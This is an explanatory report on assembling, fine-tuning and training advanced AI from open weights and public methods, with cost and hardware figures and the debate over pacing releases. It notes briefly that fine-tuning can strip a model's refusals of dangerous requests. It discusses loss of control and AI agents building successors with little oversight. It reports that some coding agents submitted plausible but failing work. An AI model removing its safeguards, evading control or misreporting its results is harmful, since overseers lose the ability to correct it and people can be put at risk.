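# Building advanced AI from open-source parts, and the case for pacing open-weight releases

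## Open weights, open software and three ways to build AI from them

An open-weight AI model is a trained model that anyone can download, run and alter on their own computers. Companies and research groups in several countries release such models, and people can use a large body of free software and published research to run them, retrain them and make new ones. These public parts raise the question of whether people, or AI systems themselves, could build highly capable AI with no central authority able to stop them. They have also prompted proposals for pacing, under which developers would delay releasing the most capable weights or release them with conditions. Supporters of pacing want time to find dangers and prepare defences before a model is released. Opponents say that open models spread research, competition and local control, and that a delay may accomplish little if people can get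 the same capability elsewhere.

### Models, weights and harnesses

The Open Source Initiative, which sets standards for open-source software, divides an AI model into three parts. The architecture is the layout of the network. The parameters, mostly weights, are learned numbers that determine what the network produces from a given input. The inference code is the software that runs the model. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Engineers measure the size of a training run in arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and the largest runs occupy thousands of expensive chips. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing by comparison, so anyone who downloads them gets the result of training without paying for it.

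Two cheaper kinds of training are fine-tuning and distillation. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of new data. It can adapt a general model to a clinic's medical notes, for example, or make the model stop refusing dangerous requests. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It requires only the other model's outputs, so it works even with a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights and sells access through a hosted service.

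A model on its own turns an input into an output and stops. An agent harness is software that lets the model carry out longer tasks. The model proposes a step, such as searching the web or running a program, and the harness carries it out, returns the result to the model and stores notes in a memory. This cycle repeats until the task is done. The same weights can therefore be used for a chatbot or a programming agent.

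### What "open" covers

Most downloadable models are "open-weight", though people often wrongly call them "open source". White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Model Openness Framework* that most developers publish the architecture and final weights but withhold the data and code behind them. In ordinary software, programmers edit the source code, so publishing it gives outsiders the same power over the program as its developers have, but a model has no single equivalent of source code.

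The Open Source Initiative approved an Open Source AI Definition in autumn 2024 (InfoQ, 2024). A system qualifies only if its developer lets anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

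That last clause does not require developers to release the data itself, and it caused the most argument. A developer may withhold material that cannot lawfully be shared, such as patient records, after describing it in detail. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* defends this exception, arguing that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Critics argue that withholding any data undermines reproducibility and security. When volunteers tested real models against the definition, a handful built largely for research passed, including Pythia, OLMo and T5. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok failed because they lacked required parts or came with incompatible terms. The definition contains no safety conditions, and the initiative regards responsible development and regulation as separate issues.

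White and colleagues divide the problem differently. They use "completeness" for how many of a model's parts the developer has published and "openness" for whether the licences leave people free to use them. Their framework lists 17 components in three classes:

| Class | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, a technical report, evaluation results and short descriptions of the model and its data |
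| II, Open Tooling | All of Class III, plus the code for training, running and testing the model |
| I, Open Science | All of Class II, plus the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a research paper and weights saved partway through training |

A release with a restrictive licence on its weights doesn't qualify for any class, whatever else it includes. The framework is stricter about data than the Open Source AI Definition, because Class I requires the datasets themselves.

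For self-built AI, the completeness of a release matters more than its licence. A licence restrains a company with lawyers far better than it restrains an anonymous user who means harm. The Class III parts are enough to run and fine-tune a model. A newcomer who wants to learn how to make the next model needs the code and data of the higher classes, or has to reconstruct them.

### Three meanings of "self-built"

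The phrase "self-built AI" can describe three different activities, and evidence about one often says little about the others.

In *assembly*, people combine downloaded weights and software into a working system. They may fine-tune the model, but they do no large training run. The system's capabilities depend mainly on the weights that someone else chose to release, though a well-made harness can improve them somewhat.

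In *training from scratch*, people produce new weights using published methods and computers they own, rent or pool. This doesn't require anyone to release a model. The obstacles are getting enough computing power, data and skill.

In *AI-run building*, AI agents do the work, which might be assembling a system, training a model or improving their own successors. People supply little beyond the first instruction. This changes who does the engineering, how fast it goes and who decides whether to continue, but the agents still need weights, chips and electricity.

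"Without central control" also needs defining. Control over an AI system includes at least the power to refuse someone access, to monitor what they do with the system, and to withdraw it afterwards. The provider of a closed model holds all three powers.

With assembly, the developer loses the power to refuse once it releases the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes release as one-directional: the developer can no longer gate access, monitor use or roll the model back. Measures that the developer runs around its own service also do not cover downloaded copies. The Chinese company DeepSeek acknowledged this in a risk policy of 3 December 2026. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reported that the policy assesses the hosted and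 downloadable versions of a model separately because the filters on DeepSeek's servers are not part of the downloaded weights.

Other parties keep some power over assembly. A website that hosts the files can delete its own copy, but not copies elsewhere. Companies that rent out computers have more power, at least over the biggest models, because running and fine-tuning these still takes substantial computing power and expertise, as Tse and colleagues note. A rental company can reject a customer or close an account, though it may see little of what the customer is running. It has no control over someone who runs a small model on a private laptop.

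When someone trains a model from scratch, no original developer can refuse permission, and nobody can withdraw a published training method. The parties with leverage are the suppliers of chips, data-centre space and electricity, and the governments that regulate them. Suppliers can refuse to sell, and a data centre can cut off a training run in progress.

In AI-run building, who can stop the agents depends on which model they run on. The provider of a closed model can suspend agents that call it, even if every other part of the project is public. When agents run on downloaded weights, stopping them is up to whoever operates the machines. If that person cannot or will not do it, only the owner of the hardware and the state can.

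### Where the worry comes from

The fear that too many people might be able to build powerful AI developed alongside the fear that too few would. OpenAI launched in December 2015 promising openness, and its co-founder Elon Musk argued that the best defence against misuse was to put AI in as many hands as possible. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) described a disagreement within the AI safety community. Many people there were afraid, with reason in Krakovna's view, of concentrating the power to create and determine the values of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

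The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the opposing case in 2017 in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He used "openness" to mean publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas, not releasing weights. He argued that if every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data still separate them, so more of them stay close to the front. Suppose that making an advanced system safe takes six months of extra work after the rest is finished. In a close race, a team that stops to do this work gives up its lead, and the more teams there are, the more likely it is that one will continue without safeguards. The argument assumes that some essential safety work can be done only late, when the system largely exists.

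Bostrom also saw benefits in openness. It makes it harder for a small group to monopolise advanced AI, and it lets outsiders, who may be less prone to wishful thinking, contribute to safety. Early openness may also do little harm, because ideas published long before the critical stage would probably have spread by then anyway. But sharing code does not make everyone equal. If hardware is scarce, openness shifts influence towards those who already have wealth and power, and governments can partly control computing power. If hardware is plentiful and one last idea is missing, openness improves a small group's chances. This argument concerns training from scratch. Open weights complicate it because they are the product of somebody else's computing power and data, the two advantages Bostrom expected to stay scarce, although anyone who wants to go well beyond the released model still needs both.

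Two years later, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* widened the question to technology in general. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, as the nuclear bomb might have done if it had required only glass, metal and a battery. The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for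 it. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

In the variant closest to self-built AI, the danger depends on how easy a destructive act is and how much harm one success does. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, civilisation might well endure. If the same team could make a pathogen able to kill billions, civilisation probably would not last more than a few years. The argument assumes that defences lag behind the means of destruction and that someone will always want to use those means. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

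The same paper contains much of the reasoning behind pacing. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Even if every possible technology arrives eventually, the order matters, and "it can still be helpful to buy a little time". A new technology may require rare equipment and expertise for its first few years, which gives others time to prepare. Delay does not solve the problem if attack has a permanent advantage over defence.

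Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, combined the two lines of thought in a scenario where very many people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe version. This becomes more likely if safe AGI is considerably harder to make, if software limits progress more than computing power does, if individuals' access to computing power grows quickly and if organisations cannot keep their software secret. In a related scenario, safe AGI arrives first but is too weak to defend against the unsafe systems that follow. Bergal extrapolated from a pattern in which large organisations made most of the advances at the frontier, the level of the best existing models, and smaller teams soon reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. The condition about software matters most, because if computing power is the real limit, most people cannot train a dangerous system from scratch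 however much they know. Bergal offered the scenario tentatively and asked readers whether it should be taken seriously.

A more recent strand of the argument is that AI techniques tend to be simple once someone has found them, and that the range of designs that could plausibly lead to AGI has narrowed enough for many competent engineers to see it roughly. For example, an agent that stays on track over a long task probably needs some mix of summarised context, searchable memory and a way of delegating parts of a plan. These candidate ingredients are far from a finished design, but once one well-funded group has worked out the details, others would lack only the money for computers and the wish to proceed. Stolen or released weights and distillation would shorten their wait. This assumes that computing power keeps getting cheaper for outsiders, which a few dominant buyers or government restrictions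 could prevent. A related conjecture is that general AI might come from combining a few known types of network with classical search algorithms and tools such as theorem provers, without any new kind of network.

Developers of open-weight models disagree about how far to act on these fears. Tse and colleagues do not include loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer an AI system or shut it down, among the risks that open release makes worse. They see no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk compared with closed release, and they would add it to their list if such evidence appeared. Z.AI, which co-wrote that judgement, publishes open-weight models itself. The judgement also covers only the evidence so far, whereas Bostrom and Bergal were writing about systems that did not yet exist. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*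 reports that DeepSeek, which also releases its weights, lists loss of control as one of four key risks, alongside cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks and harmful manipulation. According to Liu, every model the company plans to release openly must be tested in all four areas with server-side filters removed.

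## Assembling an AI agent from downloadable weights and software

Free software covers every step between downloading a model and having a working agent. A builder picks a model's weights, compresses them if necessary, loads them into a program that answers requests, connects a harness, perhaps fine-tunes the model for a task, and runs as many copies as the hardware can hold. With a small model, this takes an evening on a laptop. The largest models need a rented cluster and someone who can debug it, mostly because they take up so much memory.

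### Choosing and compressing the weights

In late 2026, open-weight models range in size from 2 billion parameters to the 2.8 trillion of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. Others include Z.AI's GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's V4-Flash, several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. On its Kimi blog, Moonshot ranked K3 below the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but above every other model it tested.

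Builders who choose a model by its benchmark scores can be disappointed. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that K3 may outscore Fable 5 on their own composite of agent tests, but they still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. They attributed this partly to the products Anthropic has built around the model, and largely to how easily developers can train for public benchmarks.

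Model size can also mislead people about what they are running. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many people believed they were running it at home. According to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), most of them were running distilled versions with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, not the full 671-billion-parameter model. Moonshot published no small versions of K3.

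Compression, or quantisation, means storing each parameter in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory to a quarter but loses some accuracy because the numbers are rounded more coarsely. Builders can do this themselves with public tools, but Moonshot had already trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights, so the download is already compact and leaves little room for further compression. Older chips cannot multiply 4-bit numbers directly, so they have to expand each block of weights during the calculation, which slows them down.

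### What Kimi K3 needs

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI arithmetic. Stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's widely used H100 card has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least 18 cards.

K3's design reduces the arithmetic but not this memory. It is a "mixture of experts" with 896 sub-networks, only 16 of which run for each token (a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word). The work per token is therefore closer to that of a 104-billion-parameter model. But the next token may use any of the 896 sub-networks, so all of them must stay loaded.

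In practice 18 cards are not enough. Hyperstack, a company that rents out accelerators, measured the actual download at 1.56 TB in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), so at least 20 cards are needed to hold it. The serving software also has to split every layer evenly between the cards, so the number of cards must divide both the 96 attention heads in K3's layers and their width of 7,168. That allows only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 cards. Sixteen are too few because each would have to hold about 98 GB, so K3 needs 32.

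The day after K3's release, Hyperstack's engineers ran it on 32 H100s at a spot price of $64 an hour, which is the rate for spare capacity that the company can take back at any time. The model produced 5.8 tokens a second for one user and 14 a second in total for four. At the four-user speed, a million tokens would cost about $1,270. Moonshot itself charges $15 per million output tokens, according to the Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026) in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*. The comparison puts the rented cluster at a disadvantage, because it was serving four users when it had room for 49 simultaneous requests, and it used older chips joined by ordinary network cables. Still, running K3 privately for a few users costs far more per token than buying access from Moonshot.

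Newer hardware does far better. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, the most prominent open serving program, reports 118 tokens a second for a single user on 16 Nvidia GB300 accelerators. Adding a small helper model that guesses several tokens ahead, which K3 then checks in one pass, raised this to 370. The team also fit K3, barely, on a single server with eight B300 cards.

Hyperstack reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators with fast links between them, because the model runs more efficiently when its experts are spread over many chips. 快刀青衣 priced 64 top-end cards at more than 17 million yuan (well over two million US dollars) and put their power draw at nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than a household supply can provide. Renting 64 H100s at Hyperstack's spot rate would cost about $3,000 a day.

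Hobbyists have looked for cheaper ways to run K3. One user on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, proposed loading it into about 1.5 TB of ordinary server memory, but posted no test of this. 爱范儿 calculated that 25 of Apple's best-equipped Mac minis would have just enough memory to hold the weights, but said the connections between them would be too slow for practical use.

### Smaller models

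Most builders do not need K3. The same arithmetic shows how quickly the requirements shrink:

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware that can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 8 B300, 16 B200 or 32 H100 cards |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 8 H200 cards |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 60 GB | One 80 GB card |
| gpt-oss-20b | about 20 billion | 10 GB | A computer with 16 GB of memory |
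| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 4.5 GB | An ordinary laptop |

vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* recipe lists hardware for K2.6, Moonshot's previous model, that fits in one server. Hyperstack's $64 works out to $2 per card per hour, so the larger gpt-oss model costs about $2 an hour to run. Anyone who already owns a suitable computer can run the smaller one for just the cost of electricity.

Small models are weaker, but the gap closes with time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. That finding predates the agent models of 2026, so it may not hold for long tasks that use tools.

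### Serving the model

Serving software loads the weights, queues requests and returns the model's output. On a laptop, Ollama does this after an installation and a single command. For a cluster, the main open options are vLLM and SGLang. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* page offers ready-made configurations for 16 to 48 of its accelerators.

These recipes reduce the skill needed, but some is still required. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) recipe is rated "hard". At launch, K3 ran on vLLM only from prepared software packages because it depended on several components not yet officially released. Hyperstack's engineers had to put a complete copy of the weights on each of four machines, 6.24 TB in total, and set up the network between them by hand. After that, the model was answering requests within eleven minutes. Hyperstack sells this kind of rental and has reason to make the job look easy, but it published its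 commands and logs, so a competent system administrator could probably follow them.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic model of open release, distinguishes the date when someone obtains weights from the date when they can use them effectively, and cites K3 as a case where the two differ. A well-funded group can start using the weights effectively within days of obtaining them, while a volunteer with one graphics card may never be able to.

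### Adding a harness, tools and memory

Good harnesses are free as well. OpenHands, OpenCode, Goose and OpenAI's Codex CLI let a model edit files and run commands. Moonshot recommends its own Kimi Code. mini-SWE-agent provides the essential functions in about 100 lines of Python, and *Mingbird* (2026) describes a harness for models of 2 and 4 billion parameters on Windows computers. An agent that runs commands also needs an isolated place to run them. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot published AgentENV, the sandbox software it used to train K3.

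The typical faults at this stage are easy to miss. For example, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, the model card for K3, specifies that the harness should send back the model's earlier reasoning with every turn. Hyperstack warns that most standard client libraries silently drop this reasoning. The agent keeps working but performs worse, with nothing in the error log to explain why.

Harnesses also differ enormously in how many tokens they use. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two hosted models on 50 command-line tasks under Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode about 1.15 million, with similar success rates of 48 and 50 per cent. Some of the gap may come from how each harness counts tokens, but a fortyfold difference matters to anyone paying for a cluster by the hour. Goose agents usually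 failed by stopping when they were stuck, while OpenHands agents more often handed over plausible work that failed the tests.

### Fine-tuning and running copies

Builders usually fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers. LoRA needs little data. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 82 of its own best attempts at planning trips, and Qwen3.5-9B on 98. On trips that neither model had seen, each model's score rose by about 0.13 on a scale of 0 to 1 (from 0.16 to 0.29 for the smaller model).

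The content of those examples mattered, because when the researchers shuffled the answers in the training data, the fine-tuned models scored below the originals. On a second benchmark, which tested tasks on websites, fine-tuning gave no improvement beyond that from a better harness. Fine-tuning K3 is a much bigger job, since even LoRA requires keeping the whole model in memory while training the extra numbers.

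Running more copies takes no new skill, only more hardware or more hosted calls. This helps most when a builder can check answers automatically, because then one success among many failures is enough. Software exploits can be checked this way, since an exploit either works or doesn't. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on versions that didn't yet have the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Running more copies helps much less when nobody can tell which answer is right.

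### How much a harness adds to fixed weights

In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that most ways of improving a finished model, such as tools and better prompting, helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Models of that period had little training in using tools, so there was a lot to gain. Comparisons from 2026 show more mixed results.

A model does badly without a suitable harness. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), the same model scored zero with an empty stub, 0.241 with a simple loop for running commands, and 0.380 with OpenCode on the paper's version of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 68 to 34 per cent when testers moved it from a coding harness to a general-purpose one.

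Competent harnesses now differ little in their results on coding tasks. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published results for software repair. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored between 23.2 and 38.8 per cent depending on the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8 per cent with the 100-line mini-SWE-agent and 77.6 per cent with the far more elaborate OpenHands. The gap was also small for K3, which scored 67.5 on the DeepSWE coding benchmark with Moonshot's own harness and 67.3 with mini-SWE-agent.

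*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), the most recent comparison, is also the most discouraging for harness builders. It tested four models on 58 series of programming requests under Codex CLI, OpenHands and a harness called pi. None of the three improved any model's first-attempt success over mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness. Under the three harnesses, GLM-5.3-Flash broke previously working features in 36 to 62 per cent of the series, compared with 26 per cent under mini-SWE-agent.

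Automatic search for better harnesses gives a similar split. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports a rise from 52.6 to 73.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but it measured this on the development tasks that guided the search, which inflates the result. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) tried ten rewritten harnesses on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which already solved 70.8 per cent of a later version of the benchmark, and none did better. The paper concludes that stronger models need less help.

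Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found evidence against that conclusion. Starace tested five closed models on general research tasks under three agent designs: a plain loop, a plan followed by its execution, and a team with a planner that divides the work, an actor that does it and a rater that reviews it. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model tested, gained the most on the harder tasks, up to 28 percentage points between its worst and best designs. But the plain loop had different web tools from the other two designs, so some of that gain may come from better search.

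This experiment is also the best available evidence on cooperating agents. The trio beat the plain loop on harder tasks for Anthropic's models but not for Google's or OpenAI's. On those tasks, writing a plan first was the cheapest and most accurate choice for Google's model. Each trio used one model in all three roles, so the experiment did not test whether different models could cover each other's weaknesses.

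Extra thinking time is easier to add, since K3 and gpt-oss both have a setting for it. It helps on hard problems but can add nothing on easy ones. When Hyperstack gave K3 a short arithmetic problem about splitting a restaurant bill, K3 used more than three times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort and reached the same correct answer.

### Whether assembly can exceed its best part

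Research cited in *CoTrace* (2026) found that better harnesses let small models recover a large fraction of frontier performance. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a better harness lets a model solve problems that were previously out of its reach, or only makes it succeed more often on problems it could already solve some of the time. A single attempt per problem cannot distinguish the two, so they ran each problem up to 128 times and counted how many problems the model solved at least once.

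On a test of classifying criminal charges, gpt-oss-20b with an optimised harness beat the much larger gpt-oss-120b with a basic one by 16 percentage points on a single attempt. The advantage disappeared by the eleventh attempt, and after 64 attempts the larger model had solved 60 per cent of the problems and the smaller one 56 per cent. Compared with its earlier performance, the smaller model solved seven new problems but failed four it had previously solved, so most of its improvement was in reliability.

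The results were better where the agent could search for information. On one question about who produced the film *Blow Out*, the basic harness repeated the original question as its second search and never found the relevant article in 128 attempts. The optimised harness searched for the name it had just learned, found the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. This extension of what the system can do came from the harness rather than the weights.

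Better harnesses again showed limits on hard tasks. Kim and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on difficult tasks in simulated phone and office apps. At medium thinking effort with the basic harness, it solved 82.5 per cent of them at least once in 128 attempts. Better harnesses raised this to between 88.9 and 92.1 per cent, but raising only the thinking effort, to high, also gave 92.1 per cent. On hard research questions, an 8-billion-parameter model barely gained and stayed below a 32-billion-parameter one.

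The kind of task explains much of this. In *WHALE* (2026), changing only the harness raised a model's success at retrieving the right documents from 27 to 61 per cent. In mathematics, harness changes brought the success rate to only 0.4 per cent, while retraining the weights brought it to 15.4 per cent. Tian and colleagues found the same division within a single task. A better harness stopped Qwen3.5-4B from looping, so it delivered a finished plan in 90 per cent of cases, up from 55, but the plans hardly improved. Improving the plans required fine-tuning, and the two changes together more than doubled the score, to 0.38. K3 proposed the harness edits, so one open-weight model was already helping to engineer an agent around another.

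With a harness, the software that runs it as an agent, a model can do more than it can alone, and a small model in a good harness can beat a larger one in a poor harness. But a builder who can run the larger model can use the better harness too. On hard reasoning, performance depends mostly on the weights, so a large improvement requires better weights. A developer who tests a model only once with a basic harness before release will underestimate what others can get out of it, because builders will keep improving harnesses after the weights are public, and some will make hundreds of attempts at a problem.

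## Training a frontier-level model with public methods and rented or pooled computers

A group that wants better weights than anyone has released must train them itself. Marin, a project with ten full-time staff at the non-profit-funded lab Open Athena, is a good test of how far such a group can get with public material. On 5 November 2026 it finished pretraining a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of which are used for any one token. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Open Athena calls the run the largest open and live training run in history in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

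### What is public and what is missing

Marin publishes nearly everything. According to the *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026), the team documented the architecture, the data and a forecast of the results on GitHub during the run. The research institute Ai2 also publishes the data and code behind its OLMo models.

Training text is not the main obstacle. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin gathered 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens, most of them from a handful of open-source labs. Removing duplicates and benchmark answers left about 23 trillion. The team then did just over 1,000 small training runs to work out how often the model should see each kind of text.

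Free software also works at this scale. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pretraining a model of about a trillion parameters on shared public computers in Europe, using two open-source packages.

Outsiders are worse off in post-training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or agent. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires training environments, which are large collections of tasks with tools and automatic graders. Feuer (2026) reports in *Post-Training in the Open* that very little good data of this kind is public and that the open-source software for it is less mature than what frontier labs use. Other new labs have bought private datasets from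 brokers and hired large engineering teams.

Marin also tried to do post-training in public, with a 67-billion-parameter model called Snowball. The team made more than 100 post-trained versions, 14 of which were steps toward the one it released. Feuer estimates that Snowball roughly matches OpenAI's gpt-oss and is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. So models with fully public recipes lag behind other downloadable models.

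Engineering experience is hard to get from papers. Hall recalls that when Marin had one full-time employee, its 32-billion-parameter run had sudden jumps in error and needed repeated repairs to finish. Before the 535-billion-parameter run, the team spent weeks looking for faults that nobody had predicted. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, describes a numerical error that affected about one run in ten, and in those runs appeared only about once in 10,000 steps. In another case, raising one setting by 20 per cent increased the worst instabilities from about 6 times the normal level to about 60 times. The next group can use Marin's public records to avoid these faults, though a bigger run may well have others.

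### What one run costs

A simple formula gives the approximate size of a training run:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Using a parameter on one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust it takes about four more. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters used for a given token require these operations.

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters, close to Kimi K3's 104 billion, on 20 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each accelerator performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of the theoretical maximum of an Nvidia H100, the run takes 3 × 10¹⁰ accelerator-seconds, or about 8.3 million accelerator-hours. About 3,500 accelerators could finish it in 100 days.

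At Hyperstack's spot rate of $2 an hour for an H100, this comes to about $17 million. But a months-long run on thousands of linked chips would probably need reserved machines, and at $4 an hour the bill would be $33 million.

Marin's figures offer a check on the assumed speed. Its run took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips over roughly 80 days, or 4.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip. That is slightly better than the assumption, but the GB200 is a much faster chip than the H100, so a small team on H100s may need more hours than the formula gives. Expert tuning can raise the speed considerably. Nvidia reports 1,648 × 10¹² FLOP per second per chip on its newer GB300s, which would cut the 8.3 million hours to about 2 million. This is the vendor's own figure, from a test on 256 chips, and there is no saving if a GB300 costs four times as much to rent as an H100.

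The $17 million also covers only the final run, not salaries, post-training, failed attempts or experiments. Marin had already trained two models with about 10²³ FLOP each to check that its design was stable, and it set aside 25 days to prepare the hardware and 15 as a buffer. A gift from the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation provided the computing power. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* describes a company that paid for its own computing power. Arcee rented 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips for just over 30 days, about the same number of chip-hours as Marin used.

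Large companies use far more hardware. Lockwood reports in *MAI-1* that Microsoft trained its MAI-Base-1 model on 8,192 GB200s, more than ten times Marin's number. Outsiders have to rely on estimates for the largest runs. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models such as xAI's Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much computation as the biggest training runs over the internet, which implies up to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would cost roughly $830 million at the $2 rate. A data centre drawing a gigawatt could perform 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 250 times the worked example.

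A start-up, a university consortium or a very rich individual could therefore pay for the training run in the worked example. The run would use roughly as much computing power as those of the GPT-4 and Llama 3 generation, but newer methods would produce a better model. Matching the largest runs of 2026 takes the budget of a major company or a state.

### How strangers can train a model over the internet

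Pooling computers might avoid the need for one rich buyer. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two activities that often share a name. In the first, a large company links its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a run of this kind, spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. In the second, people who may not know each other train a model together over the internet, so no single company controls the project. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* treats both as a challenge for governance, because they move training out of single large data centres, which are easy to detect.

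Training a model on pooled computers is difficult because the chips have to communicate so often. In a normal run, each chip processes a batch of data, adjusts the weights slightly and shares the adjustment with all the others, several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) this way over home connections would take 5,000 years.

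Newer methods get round this by communicating rarely and sending very little. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used them to train a 72-billion-parameter model. One round went as follows:

1. Each participant started with an identical copy of the model and trained it alone for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, on its own share of the data.
2. The participant's software subtracted the new weights from the old ones, which gave the total change from those 30 steps.
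3. It then compressed the change. Out of every 4,096 numbers it kept the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. That takes 896 bits in place of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. It saved the part it had left out and added most of it to the next round's change, so that small but persistent adjustments eventually got through.
4. The participant uploaded the compressed change to online storage, where a validator program scored the submissions and picked up to 20.
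5. Everyone downloaded the chosen changes, averaged them and subtracted the average from the old weights. All the copies were then identical again, and the next round began.

The exchange took about 70 seconds per round, so the chips spent 94.5 per cent of their time training.

Because anyone could join, the validator had to catch faulty and dishonest work. It measured the model's error on a small sample of text before and after applying a participant's change. It also checked whether the change helped more on the data assigned to that participant than on random data. If it helped less, the participant had probably copied someone else or skipped the work, and received a negative score. The software scaled the submissions to a typical size so that no single one could dominate the average. A blockchain coordinated the participants, who earned rewards for useful contributions.

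Anyone could join, but joining was expensive because each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 cards. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) found a way to use ordinary graphics cards. They split an 8.6-billion-parameter model, Pluralis-8B, into seven stages and gave each machine only one. Data passed through one machine at each stage in order, and the system compressed the signals between stages about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, most of them with consumer cards, and training continued despite 607 departures. The run was 63 per cent as efficient as a central H100 cluster.

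Avraham and colleagues designed the system so that no participant ever has the full weights, which lets the people who built the model keep its value. A community can therefore train a model without making it open-weight.

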